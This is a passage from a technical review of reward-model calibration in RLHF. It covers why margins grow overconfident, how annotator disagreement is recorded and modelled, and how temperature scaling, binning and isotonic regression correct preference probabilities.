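The growth does slow down. Suppose we adjust a single margin m directly, starting at zero and moving it in small steps at a rate equal to the downward slope of the loss, which is 1 / (1 + exp(m)). After training time t, the margin satisfies

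exp(m) + m = t + 1

The margin reaches about 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000, so the implied probability rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 points of margin. A neural network won't follow this exact schedule because its pairs share parameters, but it can also keep lowering its training loss by enlarging margins.

Large margins are fine if the model is nearly always right about new pairs too. They are a problem when it ranks all of its training pairs correctly but only, say, 75% of new ones. The same parameters score both sets of pairs, so margins on new pairs tend to grow along with those on training pairs, while accuracy on new pairs levels off.

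Noisy labels don't necessarily stop a reward model's margins from growing. Most pairs have only one label, so the conflicts that limit a margin usually come from the labels on similar pairs. But a large enough network can memorise the exceptions and keep enlarging its margins.

### Why the results differ

Training for a single pass gives some protection against overconfidence. Every pair is new when the model first scores it, so a large margin in the wrong direction produces a large loss, and the update makes the model less confident. On a second pass, the model may already have memorised the answer, and training then lowers the loss by widening the margin further. Both Bai and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues trained for one pass, which may help explain their low errors. However, a single pass can still include repeats. Zeng and colleagues resampled each dataset in their mixture to about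 40,000 pairs, so WebGPT's 17,106 training pairs appeared more than twice on average. They report that resampling had no significant effect on performance.

Stopping training early can also leave margins too small, because the model may not yet have learned how predictable people's choices are. This could explain the slight underconfidence that Bai and colleagues found in their mixture, but they did not test this explanation.

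Label noise tends to reduce margins if the model cannot memorise it. Suppose 95% of people prefer one response, but 20% of the labels are flipped at random. The share of labels in its favour is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 77%. A model that learns this rate is calibrated on a test set with the same noise, but looks underconfident by 18 points on a clean one. Real preference data can be very noisy. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs.

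Majority votes have the opposite effect. If 70% of people prefer a response, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will prefer it 84% of the time. A reward model trained on such votes should learn a margin of about 1.6, whereas a margin of 0.85 would match individual choices. The model would be calibrated for panels of five but overconfident by 14 percentage points about individuals.

AI-made labels can push margins further. If people split 70-30 on a comparison, an AI judge that always gives the same answer produces unanimous labels for one side. Automatic filtering can have a similar effect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a two-stage process in which people and AI systems first curate preference data together, and reward models then check further data for consistency without additional human supervision. If such checks remove labels that a reward model rates as unlikely, they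 will remove some minority opinions along with some errors. The remaining data would make people look more unanimous than they are, and a test set filtered in the same way wouldn't reveal the problem.

Mixing datasets can make margins harder to calibrate, because people's choices may be quite predictable in one dataset and close to random in another. The model needs larger margins on the more predictable dataset. If it can't distinguish the two well enough, its margins will be too small on the predictable data and too large on the noisy data. The datasets' criteria for preferring a response can also conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger models handled the combination more accurately.

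Larger models were better calibrated in Gleave and Irving's experiments. Zeng and colleagues found that the average ECE of their separately trained models fell from 0.036 at 1.4 billion parameters to 0.028 at 13 billion, but their mixed models showed no steady improvement. A larger network can learn people's preferences more precisely, but it can also memorise more of its training pairs. Which effect dominates probably depends on how many times the model is trained on each pair and how noisy the labels are.

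### Does better calibration produce better policies?

Zeng and colleagues claim that reward models with lower ECE lead to better policies. They sampled four responses per prompt from the language model Alpaca-7B, kept the one with the highest score and trained Alpaca on it. With LLaMA2-7B as the reward model, their reweighting method halved ECE from 0.028 to 0.014 at the same 72% accuracy, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy in 45% of comparisons and the alternative in 32%. But this best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of responses, so better calibration can't have caused the improvement. The two reward models must have ranked some responses differently in ways that overall accuracy didn't capture. In a second experiment, four reward models with ECEs from about 0.012 to 0.018 produced policies whose win rates differed by less than one percentage point. In *How to Evaluate Reward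 Models for RLHF*, which introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the trained policies' performance. Accuracy is therefore the better-supported basis for choosing a reward model. Calibration could matter more in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of the margins affects training, but Zeng and colleagues did not test that.

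## Do the probabilities match how people split on a single pair?

Usually they don't. Standard reward models give about as large a margin to pairs people disagree on as to pairs they agree on. A model can do this and still be calibrated on average.

Suppose people split 90 to 10 on half the pairs in a test set and 50 to 50 on the other half. The model gives a probability of 70% to the more popular response in each pair in the first half, and to one of the two responses in each pair in the second. With one vote per pair, people choose the response given 70% in 90% of the first half and 50% of the second, which averages 70%. The ECE is therefore zero, but the probability is 20 points too low in the first half and 20 points too high in the second.

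A developer can't detect the problem from the Brier score alone. The score here is 0.21, which is also the best possible score when every pair really splits 70 to 30. A model that predicted the true splits would score 0.17, but a developer with one vote per pair can't know that 0.17 is achievable until another model achieves it.

The margins are therefore also wrong for training, as they are when errors cancel between domains. Every margin is 0.85, but it should be 2.2 for the lopsided pairs and zero for the even ones.

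### How many votes does a split need?

Many datasets record only the majority's choice from a few votes on each pair. If five annotators split 3 to 2, the pair gets the same label as a unanimous one, and training pushes the model's probability towards 100% instead of 60%.

Keeping all five votes helps, but five votes give only a rough estimate of the split. If 60% of people prefer a response, the share among five random annotators has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or about 0.22. After a 3-to-2 vote, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 15% to 95%. A pair that divides the population in half will produce a vote of 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 more than a third of the time. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take about 96 annotators per pair. With fewer, researchers can still compare groups of pairs, because averaging across pairs reduces the noise.

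### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies two datasets that record every annotator's judgement. MultiPref has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. The paper counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge.

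A pair counts as diverging if even one annotator dissents, so these figures don't mean that people split evenly on a third of pairs. If every pair split the population 90 to 10, four annotators would still disagree on 34% of them. A stricter count includes only pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. These made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

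The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the reasons for disagreement. A pair can have more than one.

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
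| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

The researchers agreed only moderately when they independently assigned these categories to the same pairs. Still, most of the reasons for disagreement are differences in what people want, which create aleatoric uncertainty for a model that doesn't know who is asking. Errors are an exception, since annotators may disagree only because some of them missed a mistake, and careful checking could settle those cases.

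### Do margins shrink where people disagree?

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They also tested two large public reward models from 2024, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. If margins reflected human splits, divisive pairs would nearly always have smaller margins than pairs on which annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this held when one pair of each type was drawn at random. This statistic is called AUROC, and guessing would score 50%.

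On MultiPref, the divisive pair had the smaller margin 46% of the time for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels, 49% for Skywork and 40% for Nemotron. On HelpSteer2, the figure for the Bradley-Terry model was 48%. A small margin was therefore not a useful sign that people would disagree, and Nemotron tended to give the divisive pairs larger margins.

Language models that judge pairs directly had the same problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref named a winner in 73% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and in 76% of the most divisive pairs. When annotators disagreed about a pair in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

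These tests use three to five votes per pair, so some pairs are in the wrong group. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. With 25 votes, the standard error of a split is at most 0.10. They found that differences in reward-model scores correlated substantially less with differences in human preference on the pairs with the most disagreement. The correlation was also lower on pairs that annotators rated as similar in quality.

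The paper describes this as poorer calibration, but a correlation can fall simply because the human averages vary little from pair to pair. On pairs that divide people, those averages are all close to zero by definition, so even small errors in the model's scores will lower the correlation. A better test would convert the margins to probabilities and compare them directly with the 25-vote splits in this dataset.

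### Why one score can't represent two groups

Suppose 60% of people want short answers and 40% want long ones. We have a short answer, the same short answer with a typo, and a long answer. Everyone prefers the clean short answer to the one with the typo, but people who want short answers still prefer the one with the typo to the long one.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Best-fitting Bradley-Terry model |
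|---|---|---|
| Short vs long | 60% | 78% |
| Short with typo vs long | 60% | 42% |
| Short vs short with typo | 100% | 82% |

A reward model can match the first two rows only if it gives both short answers the same score, because each has to beat the long one by the same margin. It would then predict 50% in the third row, where everyone prefers the same answer. If the three comparisons are equally common, the model with the lowest average loss is off by 18 percentage points on each, and in the second row it favours the less popular answer.

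A Bradley-Terry margin has to represent both how much better one response is and how many people think so. A small flaw that everyone notices, such as a typo, needs a large margin, while a difference in taste needs a small one, even when it matters far more to each person.

### Training on the split instead of the majority

The simplest remedy is to train on soft labels. For a 3-to-2 vote, the training target becomes 60%, and the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training classifiers in general this way, because they already output a probability distribution and the annotators' votes estimate the true distribution better than any single label does.

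Training on a soft label has almost the same effect as training on each vote separately, since the loss for a 60% target is the average of the losses for the five votes. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the separate votes. On MultiPref, this made the model less confident in general. The average probability it gave to the response it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most of them called a tie. But the margins became no better at identifying divisive pairs, at 44% compared with 46% before.

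The small number of votes is one difficulty. Four annotators can only produce targets of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and many of these will be far from the true share. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use the level of agreement only to put pairs in order. Their method ranks a few pairs from most to least agreed upon and trains the reward model to give the higher-ranked pairs larger margins. For a unanimous pair with margin m₁ and a 3-to-1 pair with margin m₂, the loss is

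−log [exp(m₁) / (exp(m₁) + exp(m₂) + 1)] − log [exp(m₂) / (exp(m₂) + 1)]

The first term is lower when the unanimous pair has the larger margin. The second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for the pair with less agreement. If the unanimous pair has a margin of 2 and the other pair a margin of 1, the total is 0.72. Swapping the margins raises it to 1.53.

On MultiPref, this raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points over the standard loss, and it matched the standard model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' stated preference strength added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Using response times, which are often shorter for easy choices, didn't help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because MultiPref's annotators also had to fill in justifications and other ratings.

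These results show that agreement data can improve a reward model's accuracy, but not that its probabilities match human splits. The ranking loss gives little reason to expect a match. A 3-to-1 vote corresponds to a margin of 1.1, but the loss only requires the margin to be positive and smaller than a unanimous pair's.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

A soft label of 60% could come from two nearly identical responses, or from two very different ones that each have devoted supporters. A Bradley-Terry model represents both cases by the same small margin. To separate them, some researchers train reward models that output two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The mean describes how much people like the response on average, and the standard deviation describes how widely their opinions vary. If opinions follow normal distributions and are independent, then

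P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function.

Preference data don't determine the variance. Suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both standard deviations are 1. The probability that A wins is then 76%. If we multiply all four numbers by ten, it is still 76%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a rescaling never changes any preference probability. Because comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, the scaling factor could differ from prompt to prompt. And when people split evenly, the means are equal and any variance fits. Developers therefore can't use variances learned from comparisons alone to identify which prompts are divisive.

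Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two fixed quality thresholds, or anchors, and asking whether each response clears them. Say the lower threshold, "acceptable", is at 0 and the higher one, "good", is at 1. If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, the only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. In general, let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals the two shares, and τ₁ and τ₂ the thresholds. Then

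s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s z₁

They trained models on four datasets with split votes, starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives results for two of the datasets. Accuracy is measured on RewardBench, and the Brier score on the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations. The anchored model is the version with anchor labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: Brier | HelpSteer3: accuracy | HelpSteer3: Brier |
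|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 0.295 | 77.7% | 0.285 |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 0.236 | 79.4% | 0.267 |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 0.242 | 78.7% | 0.264 |
| Mean and variance, two anchors | 80.4% | 0.239 | 83.8% | 0.246 |

The anchors clearly improved accuracy, but the evidence that they improved the probabilities is weaker. On human choices, the majority-label models scored worse than a model that gives every pair 50%, which scores 0.25, and the best results in the table are only slightly better than 0.25. Soft labels accounted for most of the improvement on MultiPref, where the anchored model was no better than the plain soft-label model.

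The anchor labels also came from an existing reward model or from AI judges. Each response got one score, either above or below a threshold. The variance learned from such labels measures how hard the judge's score is to predict, which may have little to do with how much people disagree. The variance was still useful in best-of-n selection, where ranking responses by a low estimate of their reward, which penalises high variance, gave better results than ranking them by a high estimate. A separate reward model, standing in for human judgement, scored the results.

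Human ratings can set the scale of rewards, as anchors do. Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on annotators' statements that two responses were tied, slightly different or significantly different, with a fixed range of reward differences for each answer. Because those ranges are fixed, rescaling the means and variances changes the model's predictions. The model scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2 at identifying divisive pairs, with no loss of accuracy. A model that predicted the whole distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These scores are better than chance but low. Even a perfect model would fall short of 100%, because a handful of votes often puts a pair in the wrong group.

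### Several reward models that vote

Another approach is to combine several reward models. In the example of short and long answers, two are enough. The first has 60% of the vote and ranks the clean short answer first, the short answer with the typo second and the long answer last. The second has 40% and ranks the long answer first, the clean short answer second and the one with the typo last. Their combined votes match the human split exactly in all three comparisons.

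Halpern and colleagues call a set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, on every pair, the weighted share of models that favour a response equals the share of people who do. They measure the error as the mean squared difference between the two shares. The method doesn't require information about who cast which vote, but it can't recover the real groups in the population, since many different mixtures of opinion produce the same splits.

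The number of reward models needed to reach a mean squared error of ε provably grows only in proportion to 1/ε, no matter how many people there are. But even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of every split, no efficient algorithm can find a perfect set in general unless P = NP. The method therefore builds the set one model at a time. It trains each new model on the difference between the human split and the current set's vote, then readjusts all the weights.

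On all four datasets tested, two to four reward models together matched the recorded splits better than any single model that always votes for one response. Adding more models helped less, and the gains levelled off at around six. One of the datasets, PersonalLLM, uses scores from other models instead of human votes.

The comparison uses a weak baseline, a single model's vote. On a pair that splits people 70 to 30, that vote counts as either 0% or 100%, so its squared error is at least 0.09. A Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels can output 70% and have no error. The experiment therefore shows that several votes predict the split better than one vote, but leaves open whether they predict it better than a good probability from one model. The stronger argument for a set is that developers can train a separate policy on each reward model and offer users a choice of answers, whereas a single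 policy trained on the average would tend to give everyone the majority's favourite.

### Judges that state the share

A language model acting as a judge can write down the share of people it expects to prefer a response. It isn't restricted to differences between scores, so it could in principle get all three comparisons in the example right. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B to do this in two ways, each using about 50,000 votes. Supervised training used 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and the model learned to write the observed share. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 pairs with one vote each. If the judge writes p and the vote is y (1 or 0), its reward is 1 − (p − y)², which is based on the Brier score. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so one vote per pair is enough in principle.

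The test of the judges used 1,000 new pairs, each with ten votes. For Gemma, the mean squared error against the observed share of votes was 0.116 for probabilities read from the untrained model's answer tokens, 0.097 after supervised training and 0.076 after reinforcement learning. Temperature scaling, a simple correction that needs no retraining, reached 0.084, which was better than supervised training.

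Li and colleagues conclude that many pairs with one vote each are a better use of a fixed budget than fewer pairs with ten votes each. But their experiment changed the training method along with the data, so it can't separate the two effects.

Even the best judge was far off on individual pairs. Sampling noise from ten votes can account for at most 0.025 of its mean squared error of 0.076. The rest corresponds to a typical error of at least 23 percentage points per pair. The paper also reports ECEs and Brier scores, but these seem to use the majority's choice as the outcome, because the gap between the Brier score and the mean squared error varies between methods. It would be the same for every method if the scores used individual votes.

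The voters were also simulated. Gemini-2.5-Flash generated all the training votes, with a randomly chosen persona for each one. On a separate dataset with three human annotators per pair, the Gemma judge trained by reinforcement learning agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This shows that the training carried over to human majorities, but no test compared the judge's stated vote shares with human splits.

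### Correcting for each rater

If developers know who gave each rating, they can model the raters individually. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts from the fact that people use rating scales differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may give most answers between 60 and 80 while another uses the full range. The method leaves the reward model as it is and fits a line for each rater:

rating = slope × reward score + offset

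A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so the method moves each rater's slope and offset towards the population average. The weight on a rater's own estimate is τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of that rater's estimate. When τ² and V are equal, the result is halfway between the rater's own estimate and the average. As a rater provides more data, V shrinks and their own estimate gets more weight.

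Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from 75 countries. For 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting a new rating was 25.5 points with one line for everybody and 23.7 with a separate line for each person. The combined method reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% lower than with the single line. The combined method needs at least five ratings per person to beat the single line, and it made predictions worse for 28% of raters.

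Most of this improvement does not affect preference probabilities, because offsets cancel out of the margin. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. On preference pairs, the average log loss still fell by 5.7%, but the median pair hardly changed.

The correction can't represent differences in taste either. A line with a positive slope keeps responses in the same order, so the corrected scores still predict the same favourite in every pair for all but one of the 1,394 raters. Someone who likes long answers and someone who likes short ones would be predicted to prefer the same response, differing only in how strongly. On MultiPref, the correction reduced the error by only 0.5%, and in a test that grouped HelpSteer2 ratings by prompt, it more than doubled the error for two of the four base models.

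*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) adapts the reward model to each person, so it can predict different favourites for different people. The method's advantage over other methods depended on how much the people in the training data disagreed. When they disagreed little, it only matched the other methods.

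## Can wrong probabilities be corrected?

Developers can often improve a reward model's probabilities without retraining it. They collect human choices on pairs the model has not seen and use them to fit a rule that turns each of the model's margins into a better probability. However, the simplest rule never changes which of two responses scores higher, and any rule can fail on new kinds of response.

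### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every margin by the same positive number, the temperature T:

P(A beats B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / T)

A temperature above 1 moves all probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it. Developers usually pick the temperature with the lowest log loss on held-out pairs, though *Know What You Don't Know* suggests the Brier score as an alternative. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that a single temperature worked surprisingly well on most of their image and document datasets.

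For the 1,000 pairs used earlier to illustrate ECE, the best temperature is about 1.8.

| Original prediction | People agreed | Prediction at T = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52% | 53% |
| 75% | 70% | 65% |
| 95% | 80% | 84% |

The correction halves the ECE, from 0.062 to 0.031, and removes almost 90% of the calibration part of the log loss. But the middle group's probabilities go from five points too high to five points too low. That group needed a temperature of 1.3, while the most confident group needed 2.1.

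Fitting a single temperature takes little data. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.2 with 1,000 pairs like these, and from about 1.3 to 3.1 with 200. *PACT* (2026), which trains language models to give decisions as a single token, let the temperature vary with the input and fitted it on 226 examples. Average ECE on held-out data fell from 10.8% to 7.9%. The paper concludes that 226 examples were too few to learn how the temperature should vary, and that a single temperature is a reasonable default.

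An older method, Platt scaling, also adds a constant to the rescaled margin. For preference pairs, the constant should be zero. Otherwise, two identical responses, whose margin is zero, would get a probability other than 50%, and which one was favoured would depend on their order.

A single temperature can't fix errors that cancel between domains. For the earlier model that was underconfident about code and overconfident about stories, the best overall temperature is exactly 1, so the correction does nothing. Separate temperatures of 0.5 for code and 2.7 for stories would fix both errors.

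### Histogram binning

Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the error. It sorts held-out pairs into bins by predicted probability and replaces every prediction in a bin with the observed rate. In the example above, 95% would become 80%. As in a reliability diagram, each pair should go in twice, once in each order, so that the corrected probabilities for A over B and B over A add up to 100%.

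Every bin needs enough pairs to estimate its own rate. If the true rate is 70%, 100 pairs give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes 2,100 pairs. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that with B bins and a target error of ε, the number of examples required grows like B/ε². Fitting a smooth curve first and then averaging its outputs within each bin reduces this to B + 1/ε². Ignoring constant factors, 30 bins and a target error of 0.05 require 12,000 examples with plain binning and 430 with the combined method.

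Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, applied histogram binning to open reward models. They were studying how to pay and monitor annotators, including how many labels a company must check to detect careless work. That number depends on how evenly the pairs split people, because even a careful annotator's labels look almost random when opinion is evenly split. They estimated those splits using one reward model's probabilities on PKU-SafeRLHF (83,000 comparisons) and another's on Skywork (77,000 comparisons).

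To correct for possible overconfidence, they divided half of each dataset into 30 equal-sized bins of roughly 1,300 pairs, so the standard error of each bin's rate is at most 1.4 points. They then plotted calibration curves on the other half. Binning brought the curves for both reward models closer to the diagonal, but the paper gives no ECE. The corrected probabilities were mostly near 50% on PKU-SafeRLHF and further from it on Skywork's data. They calculated that a company would have to check a few hundred of an annotator's labels on data like PKU-SafeRLHF, and far fewer on data like Skywork's.

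The curves are weaker evidence about new data than they seem. The Skywork reward model and dataset come from the same developers, so the model had probably trained on many of the pairs in both halves. The bins also give average rates, not the human split on each pair. If a bin mixes pairs that split people differently, its average can be closer to 50% than the individual splits, which makes the estimated number of checks too high.

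Binning can also produce probabilities that don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose it turns a margin of 1 into 70% and a margin of 2 into 75%. If A scores one point above B and B one point above C, the corrected probabilities are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 75% for A over C. But under Bradley-Terry, the first two probabilities imply 84% for A over C. Binning therefore gives usable probabilities for pairs, but no corrected score that a policy could train on.

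### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression also replaces predictions with observed rates, but derives the bin boundaries from the data. The algorithm sorts the pairs by margin and starts with each pair in its own group. Whenever a group has a lower observed rate than the group before it, the algorithm merges the two. It stops when the rates never fall as the margin grows. For example, four groups of equal size with rates of 52%, 61%, 57% and 80% become three, with rates of 52%, 59% and 80%.

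The method can correct any distortion that leaves the predictions in the right order, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that it overfits more easily than methods with one or two parameters. The risk is greatest at the extremes. If people happen to agree with the model on all 20 pairs with the largest margins, the fitted probability there is 100%, and one disagreement on a new pair in that range makes the log loss infinite.

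*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared correction methods on the combined verdicts of several AI judges. Isotonic regression memorised the calibration data because the combined scores took only a few distinct values, so its log loss of 0.001 was meaningless. The paper recommends a smooth curve with a penalty against overfitting when there is enough data, and Platt scaling otherwise. Reward-model margins rarely repeat exactly, so this problem is less likely with them, but small samples remain risky.

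### What a single temperature leaves unchanged

Dividing every score by the same positive number preserves their order, so pair rankings, accuracy and best-of-n choices all stay the same.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the objective is the average reward, E[r], minus β times the divergence. Dividing the reward by T turns it into

E[r / T] − β KL = (1/T) × (E[r] − Tβ KL)

Dividing the reward by a temperature T gives the objective E[r]/T − β KL, which equals (1/T)(E[r] − Tβ KL). The factor 1/T is positive and the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that maximises E[r] − Tβ KL. Dividing the reward by T therefore leads to the same best policy as multiplying the penalty weight β by T. For example, a temperature of 1.8 with a penalty weight of 0.10 gives the same best policy as the original reward with a weight of 0.18.

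The explicit solution for the best policy, which Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use in their analysis, confirms this:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / (Tβ))

The temperature and the penalty weight appear only as a product.

Developers who try several penalty weights and keep the best result are therefore already searching over temperatures, even if they don't measure calibration. The equivalence does not always hold in practice. The corrected objective has gradients T times smaller, so a training run that stops early can end at a different policy unless the developer adjusts the learning rate. Dividing only the reward model's score by T also changes its weight relative to any other terms in the total reward, such as a bonus for correct formatting.

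Temperatures that vary by prompt type are more useful for training. They still preserve the ranking of responses to the same prompt, but they act like a different penalty weight for each type. In the example of code and stories, this would strengthen the reward on code and weaken it on stories. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on fine-tuning to future work.

### Where the corrected number matters

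Developers sometimes forecast how often people will prefer a new policy to a baseline by averaging the reward model's implied preference probabilities across prompts. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) ranked 184 language models this way in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. Overconfidence distorts these forecasts and can change the ranking. Suppose model A beats the baseline by a reward margin of 1.2 on every prompt, while model B wins by 6 on three quarters of prompts and loses by 6 on the rest. The forecasts are 77% for A and 75% for B. If the right temperature is 3, they become 60% for A and 69% for B. The correction puts B ahead of A, even though it never changes which of two responses is ranked higher.

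Isotonic regression suits this use well because its corrected scores have exactly the same average as the human labels it is fitted to. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) relies on this property. It fits the correction on a small labelled sample and applies it to AI judges' scores on a much larger set of responses.

Data filtering often uses a fixed threshold. Suppose a developer keeps a machine-made label only if the reward model gives it a probability of at least 90%. In the worked example, this rule keeps the 200 pairs at 95%. The developer expects people to disagree with 5% of those labels, but they disagree with 20%. A temperature of 1.8 lowers the probability for these pairs to 84%, so the rule rejects them all.

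The same is true of abstaining, where the system passes uncertain cases to a person. If a wrong choice costs ten times as much as a human check, the system should hand over any case with more than a 10% chance of error. An overconfident model that reports 5% when the true figure is 20% will fail to do so. But if the system always hands over the least certain half of cases, temperature makes no difference. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models that flag harmful content and found that a single temperature cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Skipping the least certain half of cases reduced one model's error rate from 17.3% to 8.4%, and temperature scaling could not change either figure.

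Temperature also matters when the probability is used as a training signal, as a soft label or as the reward. Suppose the policy's reward is the probability that its response beats a fixed reference response. At a temperature of 1, raising the margin from 1 to 3 adds 0.22 to the reward, and raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 0.04. At a temperature of 2, the gains are 0.20 and 0.11, so improving responses that already score well is rewarded much more. Changing the penalty weight would not have this effect, because it would scale both gains by the same factor relative to the penalty.

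### Why an old correction can fail on new responses

A correction is based on how often people agreed with the model at each margin on one set of pairs. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that calibration limits a judge's errors only on average over the comparisons used to assess it. The errors can return when the mix of comparisons changes.

For example, suppose that after correction a reward model gives an 80% probability that people will prefer the response it scores higher, in each of a large group of pairs. In half of the pairs the responses are equally long, and people prefer the higher-scored one 90% of the time. In the other half the higher-scored response is longer, and people prefer it 70% of the time. The corrected probability is right on average. If a policy then learns to write longer responses, and the second type comes to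 make up 90% of pairs, people will prefer the higher-scored response only 72% of the time. The corrected probability is then eight points too high, even though the reward model and people's tastes haven't changed.

Training a policy also produces responses unlike any in the calibration data, and the reward model may be wrong about them in new ways. To check the correction, people have to choose between new responses from the current policy, and the check goes out of date as the policy changes. A few hundred choices may be enough to re-estimate one temperature roughly, but not 30 bins.

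### Other methods called "reward calibration"

Several methods use the name "reward calibration" for corrections that address something other than the match between probabilities and human choices.

To remove length bias, Huang and colleagues assume that each score is the sum of the response's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. They estimate the bonus by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of responses of different lengths, then subtract it. Suppose a long response scores 5 and a short one scores 4, while the averages for their lengths are 4.5 and 3. The long response is 0.5 above its average and the short one is 1 above, so the short one now ranks higher. In tests on 33 reward models in 2024, the best version, which also included a fixed length penalty, raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points. The method needs no human labels, but it assumes that longer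 responses are no better on average. If people prefer them because they are more complete, the correction removes a real preference. *Causal Judge Evaluation* later included length in a correction fitted to labels, so the weight given to length could be estimated from the data.

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, correct reward models' favouritism towards particular language models. They found that some models' responses got higher scores than would be justified by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous responses. These ratings imply an expected win rate between any two models, such as 64% for a model with a 100-point lead. The method adds a constant to all of the overrated model's scores so that its average implied preference probability matches this rate. It then relabels pairs using the adjusted scores and fine-tunes the reward model on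 them. One Skywork reward model's accuracy on the chat part of the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 68.7% to 73.9%, but a reward model with little initial favouritism did not improve overall. Although the method uses human win rates, matching one average doesn't make the probabilities right on individual pairs. If the reward model is also overconfident, the constant will partly compensate for that instead of favouritism.

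Balashankar and colleagues replace reward scores with ranks. For each prompt, they sample 100 responses from the starting model, and a new response's rank is the share of them that it beats. They then transform the ranks to suit how developers will use the policy, for example with best-of-n. This raised win rates in such uses by 3 to 8% over earlier methods, with a larger reward model as the judge. Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranks, because it preserves the order of the scores. But ranks also discard the strength of preferences. If all 100 responses are almost equally good, their ranks still spread from 0 to 1, even though people would split almost evenly on every pair.

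*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models prefer responses with high confidence ratings to otherwise identical responses with low ones, even when the responses are bad. The paper proposes two remedies. The first fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on responses people chose and low confidence on responses people rejected. The second leaves the reward model unchanged and scores each response without its confidence rating. During training, it then raises the reward for confidence if that score is above the recent average and lowers it if the score is below. With Llama3-8B, the first remedy reduced ECE on a set of maths problems by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. That ECE compares the policy's stated confidence with how often its answers are correct, so it can improve even if the reward model's preference probabilities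 don't.

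## What happens when responses move away from the training data?

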